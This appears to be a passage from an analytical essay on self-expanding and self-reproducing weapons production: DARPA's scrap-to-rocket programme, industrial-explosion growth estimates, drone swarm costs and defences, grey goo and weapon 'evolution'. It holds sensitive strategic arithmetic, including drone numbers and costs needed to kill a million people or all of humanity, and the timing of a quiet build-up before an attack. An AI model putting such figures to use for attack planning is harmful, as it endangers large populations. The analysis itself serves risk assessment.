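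Containers like these shorten the last stretch of the supply line, but they still need materials delivered along it. In March 2024 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began to address that need with a programme called Rubble to Rockets. DARPA's *Enabling a New Paradigm for Flexible, Point of Need Design and Manufacturing* (2024) explains that forward production currently relies on pristine raw material, and that any change of material means a costly redesign. The agency wants a system that can use whatever metal is available locally and adjust the design to suit it. DARPA's *Rubble to Rockets (R2)* (2024), a notice to potential contractors, uses the structure of a 270 mm sounding rocket, a research rocket that flies up and falls back, as the test case, but says the method should work for any munition.

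DARPA's *R2* divides the work into three parts:

- Convert: equipment turns mixed or contaminated scrap into a usable form.
- Characterise: software predicts the lowest strength the new material is likely to have. A full analysis would take longer, and a designer mainly needs to know the worst case.
- Adaptive design: software changes the part to suit that strength and works out what the change does to the whole weapon.

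For example, if a batch of scrap aluminium is a fifth weaker than the original alloy, the software might thicken the rocket's wall, calculate the extra weight and report how much altitude the rocket loses.

Results so far concern the metal. Worcester Polytechnic Institute's *From Rubble to Rockets* (2025) announced $6.3 million from DARPA for the institute to make parts from scrap, and 3Dnatives reports that the project is expected to end in November 2027. Another contractor, Skuld, says it has cast two strong aluminium alloys directly from scrap and matched a strength usually achieved by rolling or forging. It identifies unknown scrap by grinding it and using software to analyse the light from the sparks, and it is building portable casting equipment. 3D Printing Industry, which took these results from Skuld's own announcement, notes that the programme still has to test whether the analysis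 and casting can work together at field scale.

If Rubble to Rockets succeeds, it will produce strong metal structures from scrap. Scrap aluminium has already been mined, refined and smelted, so the programme starts in the middle of the production chain, and somebody has to collect the scrap. The programme doesn't cover propellant or guidance electronics. Its most novel part for premise 1 is the design software, because a self-sufficient factory would constantly have to use materials slightly different from those specified in the drawings.

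### Launching, loading and resupply

Machines already handle the most dangerous part of some launches. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with 117 drones that its agents had hidden in wooden cabins on lorries. The cabin roofs opened by remote command and the drones flew out. But people had loaded the drones and driven them to the airfields, and the Ukrainian government said each drone had its own pilot.

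Loading is less automated than firing. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship-mounted gun, can track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, but sailors refill its magazine. In Ukraine, ground robots carry ammunition to forward positions, but usually a soldier steers each one by radio and others load and unload it.

The American start-up Foundation hopes to give such jobs to humanoid robots. In May 2026 it released a video of its Phantom robot loading a mortar. The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon* describes the robot as moving "gingerly". A promotional video can show that the robot loaded a mortar at least once, but not how often it fumbles the bomb. A trained mortar crew can drop in a bomb every few seconds, and between missions it also digs in, carries the ammunition, sets fuzes and clears misfires. Foundation says it has a $24 million Pentagon contract and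 has tested its robots in Ukraine.

### Plans for robots that build robots

A humanoid robot could in principle take over the remaining jobs without anyone redesigning the workplace, because people's tools and doorways would already fit it. Some technology executives have imagined such robots running entire supply chains. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman considered what would happen if companies built the first million humanoids in the usual way and those robots then mined and refined minerals, drove trucks and ran factories to build more robots. He gave no engineering plan for this.

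Elon Musk has described Tesla's Optimus robot as a future von Neumann machine, a machine that can reproduce itself. In January 2026 he told investors that Tesla would convert a car production line in California to make Optimus, with an eventual target of a million robots a year. On the same call he conceded that Optimus wasn't yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories.

Outside assessments are cautious too. iDNES.cz's *Humanoidní roboti míří do automobilek*, a Czech news report, says the humanoid robot industry is at the "fake it till you make it" stage, with the first attempts at practical use in car plants only starting this year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in September 2025 that humanoids won't learn fine handwork by watching videos of people, because video contains no information about touch. His argument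 applies to one way of training robots, and developers may find a better one. AI software has also improved faster than many sceptics expected. Repair work would still be hard for humanoids, because it combines fine touch with diagnosis, awkward spaces and unfamiliar faults, and a mistake can damage the machine further.

### Links that nobody has joined

Companies have connected some neighbouring stages of production. In the Pilbara, driverless trucks feed a mostly autonomous railway that takes ore to port, and staff in Perth control parts of the port remotely. At FANUC, finished robots travel automatically to the test area. In each case, a single company owns the connected stages, handles a standard product and controls the setting, and people remain on call at every stage.

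Nobody has publicly shown an unattended link from refinery to parts factory, where materials arrive from many suppliers in different forms and someone has to check their quality. Nor has anyone publicly shown one from parts factory to weapons line, particularly at the point where explosives go in, or from the factory gate to a launch site under fire. No system turns combat reports into a tested new design and puts it into production without engineers. The biggest gap is that no mine or factory makes its own spare parts and fits them without mechanics. Current practice therefore includes some cases of step 1 and short stretches of step 2, the automated supply chain, but none of step 3, self-sustaining production.

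| Stage | Most automated example | Remaining human work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines, with over 90 per cent of trucks driverless | Digging, loading, blasting, repairs and remote supervision | Rock, weather and breakdowns vary |
| Refining | Chemical plants and smelters under automatic control | Supervision, sampling and large periodic overhauls | Heat and corrosion damage the plant |
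| Parts | FANUC's servo-amplifier line | Supply, maintenance and, in its machine-tool plant, some spindle assembly | Exacting work and a long list of outside suppliers |
| Assembly | Xiaomi's phone plant, 81 per cent automated by its own figure; weapons plants are far behind | Nearly all drone assembly, including at Arsenal-1 | Loose wiring, explosives and frequent design changes |
| Deployment | Ukraine's remotely opened drone launchers | Arming, packing, transport and usually piloting | Rough ground and enemy fire |
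| Repair and replacement | Software that predicts when mining machines will fail | Nearly all diagnosis and repair | Unfamiliar faults in awkward places |
| Redesign | Rubble to Rockets' adaptive-design software, still in development | The original design, testing and approval | Proving that a changed weapon works |

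## How fast output could grow and how much would be catastrophic

No weapons maker in 2026 builds its own machinery without people, so nobody has measured how fast a self-expanding system would grow. The available estimates are calculations, mostly by researchers who study advanced AI and are considering the whole economy. They range from output doubling every few years to doubling every week. Over ten years, output would grow about tenfold if it doubled every three years and about a thousandfold if it doubled every year, so premise 2 depends heavily on which estimate is right.

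### Compound growth and what slows it

A factory that makes only weapons turns out roughly the same number every month, while the capacity of a self-expanding one compounds. At a steady growth rate of g per year,

doubling time = 0.693 / g

This assumes that new machinery starts work the moment it exists. In practice builders have to pour foundations, install the machines and connect the power. If a delay of L years separates a plant's output from the new capacity it becomes, the actual growth rate r satisfies

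r = g × e^(−rL)

A system that would double its output every six months if new machines took no time to build would double it only once a year if they took one year to build, and every 1.7 years if they took three. Making the machines work faster brings smaller and smaller gains, because the building time stays the same.

Wear slows growth most in systems that already grow slowly. If a tenth of the machinery wears out each year, a one-year doubling time lengthens to about 14 months, and a three-year doubling time to more than five years.

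Growth also depends on whichever necessary part is hardest to expand. A system that can double its robots every six months but its chip plants only every three years will soon have too few chips for its robots. Its managers can shift effort from robots to chip plants, which helps if the plants lack steel, machines or labour. It doesn't shorten steps that take a fixed time, such as the months engineers need to get a new plant working reliably.

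### Estimates of an "industrial explosion"

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use the term "industrial explosion" for a rapid, sustained acceleration in industrial growth. They assume that AI has reached human level and that dextrous robots can replace almost all skilled labour. They argue that in the past machines needed people to work with them, so a shortage of people eventually limited what additional machines could produce.

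One calculation of how fast output could grow starts from construction times. New power stations and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, not counting time for permits, and Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in ten months. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them were doing so at any time, their number would double about every two and a half years.

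Their other calculation is financial. A $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock could replace about $250,000 worth of labour a year and cost perhaps $25,000 a year to run. It would pay for itself in under six months, and an owner who spent all the earnings on more robots could double the number in that time.

The second result is better evidence about profit than about production. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, does a similar calculation for a $30,000 robot and gets a payback time of six weeks, but nobody could build a copy of a steelworks in six weeks. A robot needs machines to work with, and its earnings would fall as other robots competed for the same work. With building times of one to three years, the delay formula lengthens a six-month doubling time to between 1 and 1.7 years.

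Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, based his own growth estimate on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how quickly industry could mobilise. Binder took the US government's 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and assumed that robots and AI did all the work. He then used a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he included construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, the doubling time would be 20 months.

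This estimate is the most useful because it covers the whole supply chain, including power stations, mines and machine-tool makers. Binder also assumes no new technology, and finds that a tenfold rise in the cost of the robots and chips would barely change the result.

But the yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the robots. Starting from today's industry, Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Machine tools would be scarce at first, and investors would bid against one another for them and for construction workers. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. A government preparing for a war in five years would therefore spend most of that time in this slow early phase.

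Two of MacAskill's colleagues at the research organisation Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2025), study the stages in more detail in *The industrial explosion*. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would then copy themselves about once a year using present-day physical technology. Eventually, molecular-scale manufacturing might shorten the doubling time to days or weeks. In a later podcast conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources would set.

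The shortest estimates of doubling time are based on comparisons with living things. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, and floating duckweed in less than 48 hours. One reader of Hadshar and Davidson's work objected that they shouldn't treat biology as an upper limit, because evolution may not have produced the fastest possible design. The objection is fair, but these organisms don't smelt ore or machine hard metal, and fruit flies eat food that other organisms have already made. Their growth shows that fast self-copying is physically possible, but it is weak evidence of how quickly factories could double.

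All these estimates assume AI that can do essentially every job in industry, including the repairs that still need mechanics today. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because people freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the remaining one. They would need training, and some of the remaining tasks might be the hardest to learn. But his point weakens the link between premises 1 and 2, because a weapons industry that grew twentyfold with the help of human mechanics wouldn't be self-sustaining, yet its neighbours would have nearly as much reason to worry as if it were.

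### Ore, energy, land and heat

Raw materials would do little to limit growth at first. Mining accounts for about 1 per cent of output in Binder's tables, so growth would slow only a little even if ore became much more expensive. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy was several times larger. At today's production costs, an economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

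MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the sunlight falling on less than 2 per cent of the oceans would supply 100 times as much energy as the world uses now. Commercial solar panels capture only about a fifth of the light that hits them, so they would have to cover an area several times larger. By their own figures, panels covering even 2 per cent of the oceans would contain about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times as much as all known and estimated deposits hold. MacAskill and Moorhouse say miners could turn to rock that contains less copper. Ordinary rock is about 0.006 per cent copper, so by the extraction formula from NASA's lunar study, each kilogram of copper would require about 18 tonnes of rock. A typical copper mine now handles roughly a hundredth as much rock per kilogram.

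Heat sets a firmer limit, because nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. If the extra energy came from nuclear plants, a hundredfold increase in energy use would warm the Earth directly by about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. After a little over three more doublings of energy use, the direct heating would be ten times as great.

A hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings, so a whole economy that doubled every year would reach the limits set by the planet's size within a decade. A weapons industry starts as a small part of the economy and could grow a hundredfold without coming near those limits. Building times and scarce machinery would constrain it much more.

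### The record of fast build-ups

American factories delivered about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. No other large weapons programme better supports a one-year doubling time. But most of the growth came from converting car plants, hiring millions of people and drawing on an economy far larger than the aircraft industry. Growth slowed as these resources ran short, and output rose by only about an eighth between 1943 and 1944. New plants took time even in an emergency. Ford broke ground for its bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, in the spring of 1941 and reached its target of one bomber an hour in 1944.

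Ukraine's plans for small attack drones implied a similar pace between 2024 and 2025, but its workshops too could draw on existing industry, in this case Chinese parts factories.

Over longer periods, growth has been slower. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates that the number of new industrial robots installed in China each year doubled every 37 months between 2011 and 2023. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the world's solar capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold since 1976, which also works out to a doubling about every three years. Both industries grew to meet demand rather than as fast as physically possible, so a determined government could probably double output in less than three years. But no heavy industry has doubled its output every year for a decade, even with human workers to do what machines could not.

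### Factories first, weapons later

A government with a self-expanding factory would have to decide when to switch from making machinery to making weapons. In a simple model of this choice, the government wants as many weapons as possible after T years. Let K be the factory's capacity, measured by how much output it took to build. K grows at rate g if all output goes into expansion, while the factory makes gK worth of weapons each year if all output goes into weapons.

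One unit of output can become a weapon now or new capacity. New capacity makes g weapons a year for the rest of the period, so it is the better choice if more than 1/g years remain. The best plan is therefore to build only factories until 1/g years before the end, and then only weapons. Starting from K0,

weapons with expansion first = K0 × e^(gT − 1)

weapons made from the start = K0 × gT

The first formula holds when gT is greater than 1. If the horizon is shorter, the government should start making weapons at once. The five-year totals for the two plans are given below as multiples of the original factory.

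| Doubling time | Weapons from the start | Expansion first | Weapons production begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.9 | 377 | Less than 9 months before the end |
| 1 year | 3.5 | 11.8 | About 17 months before the end |
| 2 years | 1.7 | 2.1 | Nearly 3 years before the end |
| 3 years | 1.16 | 1.17 | More than 4 years before the end |

With a six-month doubling time, a $1 billion factory would lead to $377 billion worth of weapons in five years. Production would go entirely into expansion until the last nine months, so inspectors looking for weapons would have little to find before then. With the three-year doubling time typical of robots and solar panels, expanding first would yield only about 1 per cent more weapons than making them from the start. The advantage is modest at a two-year doubling time and becomes alarming somewhere near Binder's one-year figure.

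The model leaves out building delays, wear, shortages, storage and training. A one-year building delay alone would cut the six-month case to something like the one-year row. The model also assumes that the same machinery can make either factories or weapons. Lathes can't make explosives, so in practice the government would have to build explosives works and assembly lines before the switch, and others might notice them. However, the model also leaves out an advantage of making weapons late, which is that they would be more up to date. This matters a lot when designs go out of date as fast as they do in Ukraine.

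The calculation's biggest omission is that nobody knows T. In the six-month case, an enemy who attacked after four years would face a country with 256 times its original factory capacity and no new weapons. A cautious government would make some weapons earlier, but each one made on the first day would mean giving up 377 at the end. With faster growth, it would have to give up even more.

### How many weapons make a global catastrophe

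In a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophic risk, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke define a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths within a few years, spread across several regions of the world. They chose that figure because it lies between two that researchers had used before, 10,000 deaths, which might not count as a global catastrophe, and ten million, which would. This threshold is low by the standards of war, since the Second World War killed more than 50 million people with weapons from fully staffed factories.

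At the other extreme, Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, asks what it would take for drones to kill everyone. He wrote in 2018, soon after a campaign film called *Slaughterbots* had shown tiny drones hunting people down. Rounding the world's population up to ten billion and allowing one drone for each person, he found that the cheapest suitable drones, at $30 each, would cost $300 billion even if none failed. He thought a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon. From this and other objections he derived a set of conditions for drone swarms to become a global risk:

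- Drones cost less than $10 each, and perhaps less than $1.
- They can travel more than 1,000 km, possibly with the help of larger carrier drones.
- They can get through defences, and they outnumber the people they attack.
- More advanced AI arrives late enough for states to build drone armies first.
- The world is in an arms race or a global war, or a command error or cyberattack sets the drones off.

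Turchin put the chance of human extinction from drone swarms at about 1 per cent. He thought it much more likely that they would contribute to a wider catastrophe, such as a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons. One of his inputs, a forecast that 67 million consumer drones would be sold in 2021, now looks too high. According to Maas and colleagues, only about five million were sold in 2020.

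Maas and colleagues doubted that autonomous weapons could reach even the million-death threshold in the near term, mainly because of production and cost. In 2019 the defence publisher Jane's expected governments to buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. Maas and colleagues also examined the physicist Anthony Aguirre's estimate that killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. He assumed that each drone would cost $100 and half would succeed, then doubled the total to cover delivery. They concluded that swarms would probably cost somewhat, but not dramatically, more than existing weapons of mass destruction for the same destruction. They acknowledged that a state determined to build swarms could change this assessment, and that the world's civilian drone factories could make an attack on that scale feasible if all of them switched to weapons.

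### The same sums with today's drones

The production argument no longer holds. At its planned 2025 rate of about 4.5 million a year, Ukraine would buy 2,000 attack drones about every four hours, though Jane's presumably had larger and more expensive aircraft in mind. The Week's *A killer robot revolution* says small military drones can cost as little as a few hundred dollars, but even that is several times Aguirre's figure. At $500 each, the number and cost of drones needed to kill a million people depend mostly on what share of them succeed.

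| Share of drones that kill one person | Drones needed | Cost without delivery |
|---|---|---|
| One in two, as Aguirre assumed | 2 million | $1 billion |
| One in four | 4 million | $2 billion |
| One in 55, a rough estimate from the war in Ukraine | 55 million | $28 billion |

The middle row is based on Choussat (2026), who writes that 75 per cent of some types of drone never reach their targets, and on the assumption that the rest all kill. The last row is based on Russian casualties, which The Week puts at tens of thousands of dead and wounded each month, up to 90 per cent of them caused by drones. If the total is 30,000 a month and Ukraine uses 4.5 million drones a year, it uses about 14 for each casualty, or about 55 for each death if one casualty in four dies. This estimate is very rough, because the figures come from different years and many of the drones attack vehicles or positions.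 Soldiers in foxholes are also harder to kill than people in a city.

Even the 55 million drones in the last row equal only about twelve years of Ukraine's planned purchases, and a large industrial power could afford them. A state could therefore reach the million-death threshold with ordinary, staffed factories and wouldn't need self-expanding ones, so premise 2 is easier to satisfy at this threshold than it seems.

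Extinction would probably require far more drones. Eight billion, about one per person, would cost $4 trillion at $500 each, and buying them at Ukraine's rate would take about 1,800 years. A production system that started at Ukraine's rate would need about 11 doublings to make that many in a single year. That would take 11 years at Binder's growth rate and more than 30 at the historical one.

Killing on this scale would still cost more with drones than with nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues cite estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 140,000 people, so eight warheads with similar effects would kill more than a million for well under $500 million, excluding the cost of missiles and the weapons programme. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore worry about nuclear arsenals as well as drones. They argue that if industry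 became a thousand times larger, governments could build far more warheads, and a nuclear winter would become much more likely. However, most of the past growth in destructive power came from the invention of nuclear weapons rather than from larger factories.

### Range, targeting and defence

The older question of whether drone swarms belong with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons returned in 2026. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, an announcement of a talk by the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, compares them to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and perhaps small nuclear ones. Choussat argues that states will gradually create a new class of weapon of mass destruction as they make drones more autonomous to get past jamming. He points out that killing civilians indiscriminately takes less skill than finding a camouflaged tank, so drones could be capable of massacres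 before they can do most battlefield work.

His point about skill is sound, but it removes only one obstacle. Range is another large one, because price rises steeply with distance. A $500 quadcopter usually flies less than 20 km. HuffPost Greece's *Φονικά σμήνη ιπτάμενων ρομπότ*, a report on American swarm programmes, gives a price of $8,000 for an attack drone used in Ukraine with a range of 100 km. The Iranian Shahed-136, which can fly more than 1,000 km, costs about $35,000. Turchin's $100 billion would buy 200 million of the quadcopters, 12.5 million of the $8,000 drones or fewer than three million Shaheds. A Shahed's warhead can kill many people at once, so counting one death per drone would understate the danger, but a Shahed costs 3,500 times as much as the $10 drone in Turchin's conditions. Ships, lorries or aircraft would have to carry the cheap drones close to their victims, and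 defenders can search or attack those carriers. To cause a global catastrophe, as Maas and colleagues define it, attackers would have to do this in several regions.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one insect-sized killer drone for every person on Earth could fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. They give the volume of a 4 by 4 by 2 cm space as 16 cubic centimetres, but it is 32. With the correct figure, ten billion drones would need a hangar about a quarter larger. This hardly affects their argument, because storage is not the difficult part. Maas and colleagues doubt that drones so small could do much more than reconnaissance, given their limited power, range and payload.

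Targeting is improving quickly. *Bloomberg*, a Russian report by RTVI on the news agency's coverage, describes a test on a Maryland farm in which an operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and assigned each of five quadcopters a part of it to hit. The quadcopters, carrying chalk instead of explosives, then flew into the tank one after another. The head of Auterion, which ran the test, says drones with its software have made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. For now a person confirms each target the AI selects, but he says a system could work without that step.

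Another supplier, Shield AI, claims that its software has raised the share of drones that hit their targets from one in ten to ten in ten, according to HuffPost Greece. If that held in general use, an attacker would need only a tenth as many drones for the same number of hits, but the figure comes from the company selling the software, and opponents adapt. Flying many drones at once is a separate skill, and easier than hitting targets. *What Is A 'Jellyfish' Drone Swarm* (Butson, 2026) mentions a light show in May 2026 with 33,615 drones in the air at once. Light show organisers, however, can plan every flight path in advance and face no opposition.

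Shooting down drones can cost too much even when it works. Defenders have shot down most of Iran's drones, The Week reports, but have used up large stocks of interceptor missiles that cost $4 million to $12 million each. Even the cheapest costs as much as 114 of Iran's Shahed drones. Jamming doesn't affect drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, and has little effect on those that find their own targets.

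Weapons that damage a drone's electronics are more promising against large numbers. Centrum.cz's *Sestřelit jeden nestačí. Roje dronů ukazují děsivou podobu války budoucnosti* reports that a radio-frequency weapon hit two swarms in a single engagement during British trials and disabled more than 100 drones in total. An attack on a city with a million drones would be far larger. The report adds that a laser usually hits one target at a time and works less well in bad weather, while a microwave beam can hit several but may also damage the defender's own equipment.

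Wouters (2026), in a policy brief on the war with Iran, calls for layered defences that include cheap, mass-produced counter-drone systems alongside expensive missiles. The growth model also applies to these systems. A country that can double its output of attack drones every year can do the same with small interceptors, so fast growth alone doesn't favour the attacker. But the attacker chooses the time and place, so a defender that wants to protect every city needs its interceptors ready before the attack.

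## What it would mean for weapons to copy themselves and evolve

Premise 3 is that the system could change its own designs without an engineer deciding how. Copying and change go together in living things, but machines can do one without the other. NASA's lunar factory would have copied itself from fixed plans, while Ukrainian workshops keep altering their drones without copying themselves.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

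Most machines make things simpler than themselves. A lathe, for example, is far more complicated than the shaft it cuts. In the late 1940s John von Neumann asked how a machine could make something as complicated as itself, and whether its descendants could become more complicated still. Taylor and Dorin describe the design he had proposed by 1948, which he developed in the posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). It has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape that carries a coded description of all three. The machine reproduces in three steps:

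1. The control unit feeds the tape to the building unit, which reads the description as instructions and builds a second set of units from spare parts.
2. The control unit feeds the same tape to the copying unit, which duplicates it symbol by symbol without interpreting it.
3. The control unit passes the duplicate tape to the new machine, which can now reproduce as well.

Copying the tape avoids an endless regress. If the tape had to describe everything in the new machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of that description, and so on.

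Copying the tape also lets the machine pass on changes. Suppose one symbol on the tape changes, so that it now describes a robot arm two centimetres longer. The building unit gives the offspring the longer arm, and the copying unit puts the altered symbol on the offspring's tape, so the next generation has the longer arm too. Damage to the machine itself is usually not passed on. If the parent loses a bolt, its tape still describes the bolt, so the offspring gets one.

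The tape can also describe something that plays no part in reproduction. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* labels this product D and shows how a change in its description alters later generations. In a weapons factory, D would be the weapon. An error in the description of the building unit often leaves a machine that can't reproduce, which ends that line, but an error in D's description can last indefinitely because a factory with a bad missile design copies itself just as well as a factory with a good one.

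Von Neumann completed a detailed design only for an abstract self-copying machine, a pattern of about 200,000 squares on an imaginary grid. Nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer for another forty years. Taylor and Dorin point out that he left out fuel, energy and self-maintenance. He showed that a machine can copy itself and pass on changes without logical contradiction, but he assumed away most of the problem of closure.

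### Replicators that feed themselves

A self-expanding factory could use von Neumann's scheme while keeping its designs and controls at a central site. A free-living replicator would be a single machine that carries its own instructions and builds copies of itself from whatever materials it finds, as a bacterium does. An enemy could bomb the factory or cut off its power, but free-living replicators would have no central site to attack.

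The engineer K. Eric Drexler made such replicators famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about building things molecule by molecule. He imagined one that copied itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion, if the chemicals lasted. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this the grey goo problem.

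In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast self-copying nanomachines could consume the biosphere. His smallest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms and takes at least 100 seconds to copy itself. Before accounting for anything that would slow them, he calculated that a single replicator and its copies could turn all the carbon in living things into more replicators in about two hours.

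Travel time would limit how fast replicators could spread. Drifting from a single site on a wind of 10 metres per second, they would need more than three weeks to cover the Earth, although an attacker who released them at 10,000 sites could cut that to about six hours. Scarce elements could also slow copying. Living matter contains plenty of carbon but little sulphur, and waiting for enough sulphur could make the designs Freitas examined up to 41 times slower to copy themselves.

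Heat is a harder limit to avoid. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of replicator would release 100 megajoules, so converting the Earth's roughly 5 × 10^15 kg of living matter would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. Keeping the warming to 4°C would limit the replicators to about 10^16 watts, roughly 500 times humanity's present energy use. At that rate, the conversion would take about 20 months. Faster replicators would give off more heat, so satellites would detect them sooner.

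The 20-month estimate depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. A process a thousand times more efficient, which Drexler thought possible in theory, would cause the same warming in about 14 hours, though Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. His conclusion that defenders would have early warning in every case also looks too optimistic for replicators that live in the air on carbon dioxide and sunlight. By his own figures, they could block out the Sun in two days, with only three and a half hours between a 1 per cent dimming and a fully blocked sky. Sensitive dust counters might detect them earlier, but his proposed defence, a worldwide net carried by 88,000 tonnes of tiny robots, would have to be built in advance.

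Freitas thought such replicators were very unlikely to arise by accident, and Drexler came to think that manufacturers had no reason to build them. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that free-living replicators would be needlessly complicated and inefficient. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, lists what each one would have to carry:

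- a means of moving around
- a shell to keep out harmful chemicals and ultraviolet light
- a full set of blueprints and a computer to read them
- a chemical system for breaking down whatever it finds
- equipment for turning the results into new machinery

A factory doesn't need most of this. Its machines stay in fixed positions, receive prepared chemicals, and stop working if removed. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway machines had diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition.

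Phoenix and Drexler's argument suggests that an accidental release is less likely, but it doesn't rule out rapid growth. Drexler had earlier designed a desktop factory weighing about a kilogram. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own parts. At that rate, one kilogram of factory would grow to nearly 17,000 tonnes in a day, if its owners could supply the chemicals and power and remove the heat.

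Nobody is close to building such a factory. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) found that the technology is still at an early stage and that scaling up from tiny structures is a huge barrier. A free-living replicator made of conventional machinery would hardly differ from a mobile factory. Even the lowest estimate for NASA's lunar seed was 63 tonnes, without a chip plant.

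### Whether an army would want one

EATR, the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, helps show where foraging ends and reproduction begins. Robotic Technology, a small American company, developed the concept in the 2000s with money from DARPA, but the robot never entered service. It would have found plants, gathered them with a mechanical arm and burned them to power a steam engine. The company estimated that 68 kg of vegetation would power it for about 160 km. When news reports in 2009 claimed that the robot would consume corpses, the company and its engine supplier announced that it would use only plants as fuel.

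EATR would have gathered its own energy by burning plant material such as branches, but it couldn't have made its own parts. It had nothing like von Neumann's building and copying units, so a group of EATRs could not have grown on its own and would have shrunk as vehicles broke down. The project suggests that an army would pay for a machine that finds its own energy, but not for one that also copies itself. A vehicle that needs no fuel deliveries would solve a real problem for commanders, whereas one that stopped to smelt ore to build copies of itself would be slower and easier to find.

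The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought grey goo had "essentially no military and no commercial value", though someone might use it for blackmail. There are good reasons to agree, since grey goo would consume whatever it could digest on both sides of the front, and its users might be unable to call it back. A state advanced enough to make it could also make more useful weapons with less effort. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a 2004 passage in which Drexler similarly argued that ordinary weapons made with the same technology would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment, so the main concerns were military competition and arms control.

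But governments have sometimes developed weapons they couldn't fully control. The Soviet Union prepared smallpox as a weapon, although the virus copies itself and can spread back to the side that released it. Soviet planners could vaccinate their own people, and a government with replicators might believe it had a similar defence. A government that expected its factories to be bombed might also value a weapon that didn't need them.

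Freitas thought a deliberate attacker would do best to let the replicators multiply quietly, then have them all stop copying and start destroying. A fast-growing arsenal also gets its largest output by building factories first and weapons later. Defenders would have several advantages during the quiet phase. They could prepare large stocks of defensive machines, these machines wouldn't have to spend effort on reproducing, and breaking a complicated machine usually takes less work than building one. Freitas thought only the advantage of preparation would remain fully effective once the destruction began.

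### What counts as evolution

A population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, if offspring inherit some of the variation, and if the variation affects how many offspring each member leaves. Plant and animal breeders use a simple formula for the result:

change per generation = h² × S

S is the difference between the selected parents and the average, and h², the heritability, is the share of that difference that passes to the offspring. Suppose the reusable drones that return from a mission are 10 km/h faster than the average of their batch. If a fifth of the difference comes from their design files, a new batch built from those files will be 2 km/h faster. If the whole batch came from a single file, h² is zero and the next batch will be no faster, because the survivors' extra speed came from something else, perhaps fresher batteries or a tailwind.

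People use "evolution" for at least three ways in which weapons might change.

| Process | Where new variants come from | How a change is passed on | What decides which variants continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying errors | Random faults in the design files | The machine copies the faulty file | How long each machine survives and how fast it reproduces |
| AI redesign | Changes that software proposes | The software saves a new file | Simulations, tests or combat results |
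| Engineers' redesign | Changes that people propose | Drawings, software and training | Engineers, commanders and buyers |

Evolution through copying errors would most resemble evolution in nature, but it would be a poor way to improve weapons. A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it succeeds, so selection by survival would favour drones that missed. A free-living replicator that lost the instructions for its warhead would have less to build, so it could reproduce sooner. This process might produce machines that were hard to get rid of but probably less well armed.

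The process would be slow too. A factory that takes a year to copy itself has only ten generations in a decade, while the fastest bacteria can have ten in about three hours. Most random changes would also break something. The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin reported in *Artificial Life* (1990) that random changes to the code of computer viruses were almost always destructive, so the viruses of their day developed mainly because programmers rewrote them.

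Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to evolve extremely fast because their designs could be changed deliberately. They described this evolution as partly Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. Lamarck was wrong about giraffes, but people do pass on what they learn during their lives, and an intelligent machine that could edit its own design could pass on improvements to its offspring. Farmer and Belin compared this to a giraffe that realises a longer neck would help its young and does the genetic engineering itself. They thought people would do the editing at first, as engineers already do when they revise a car's blueprints.

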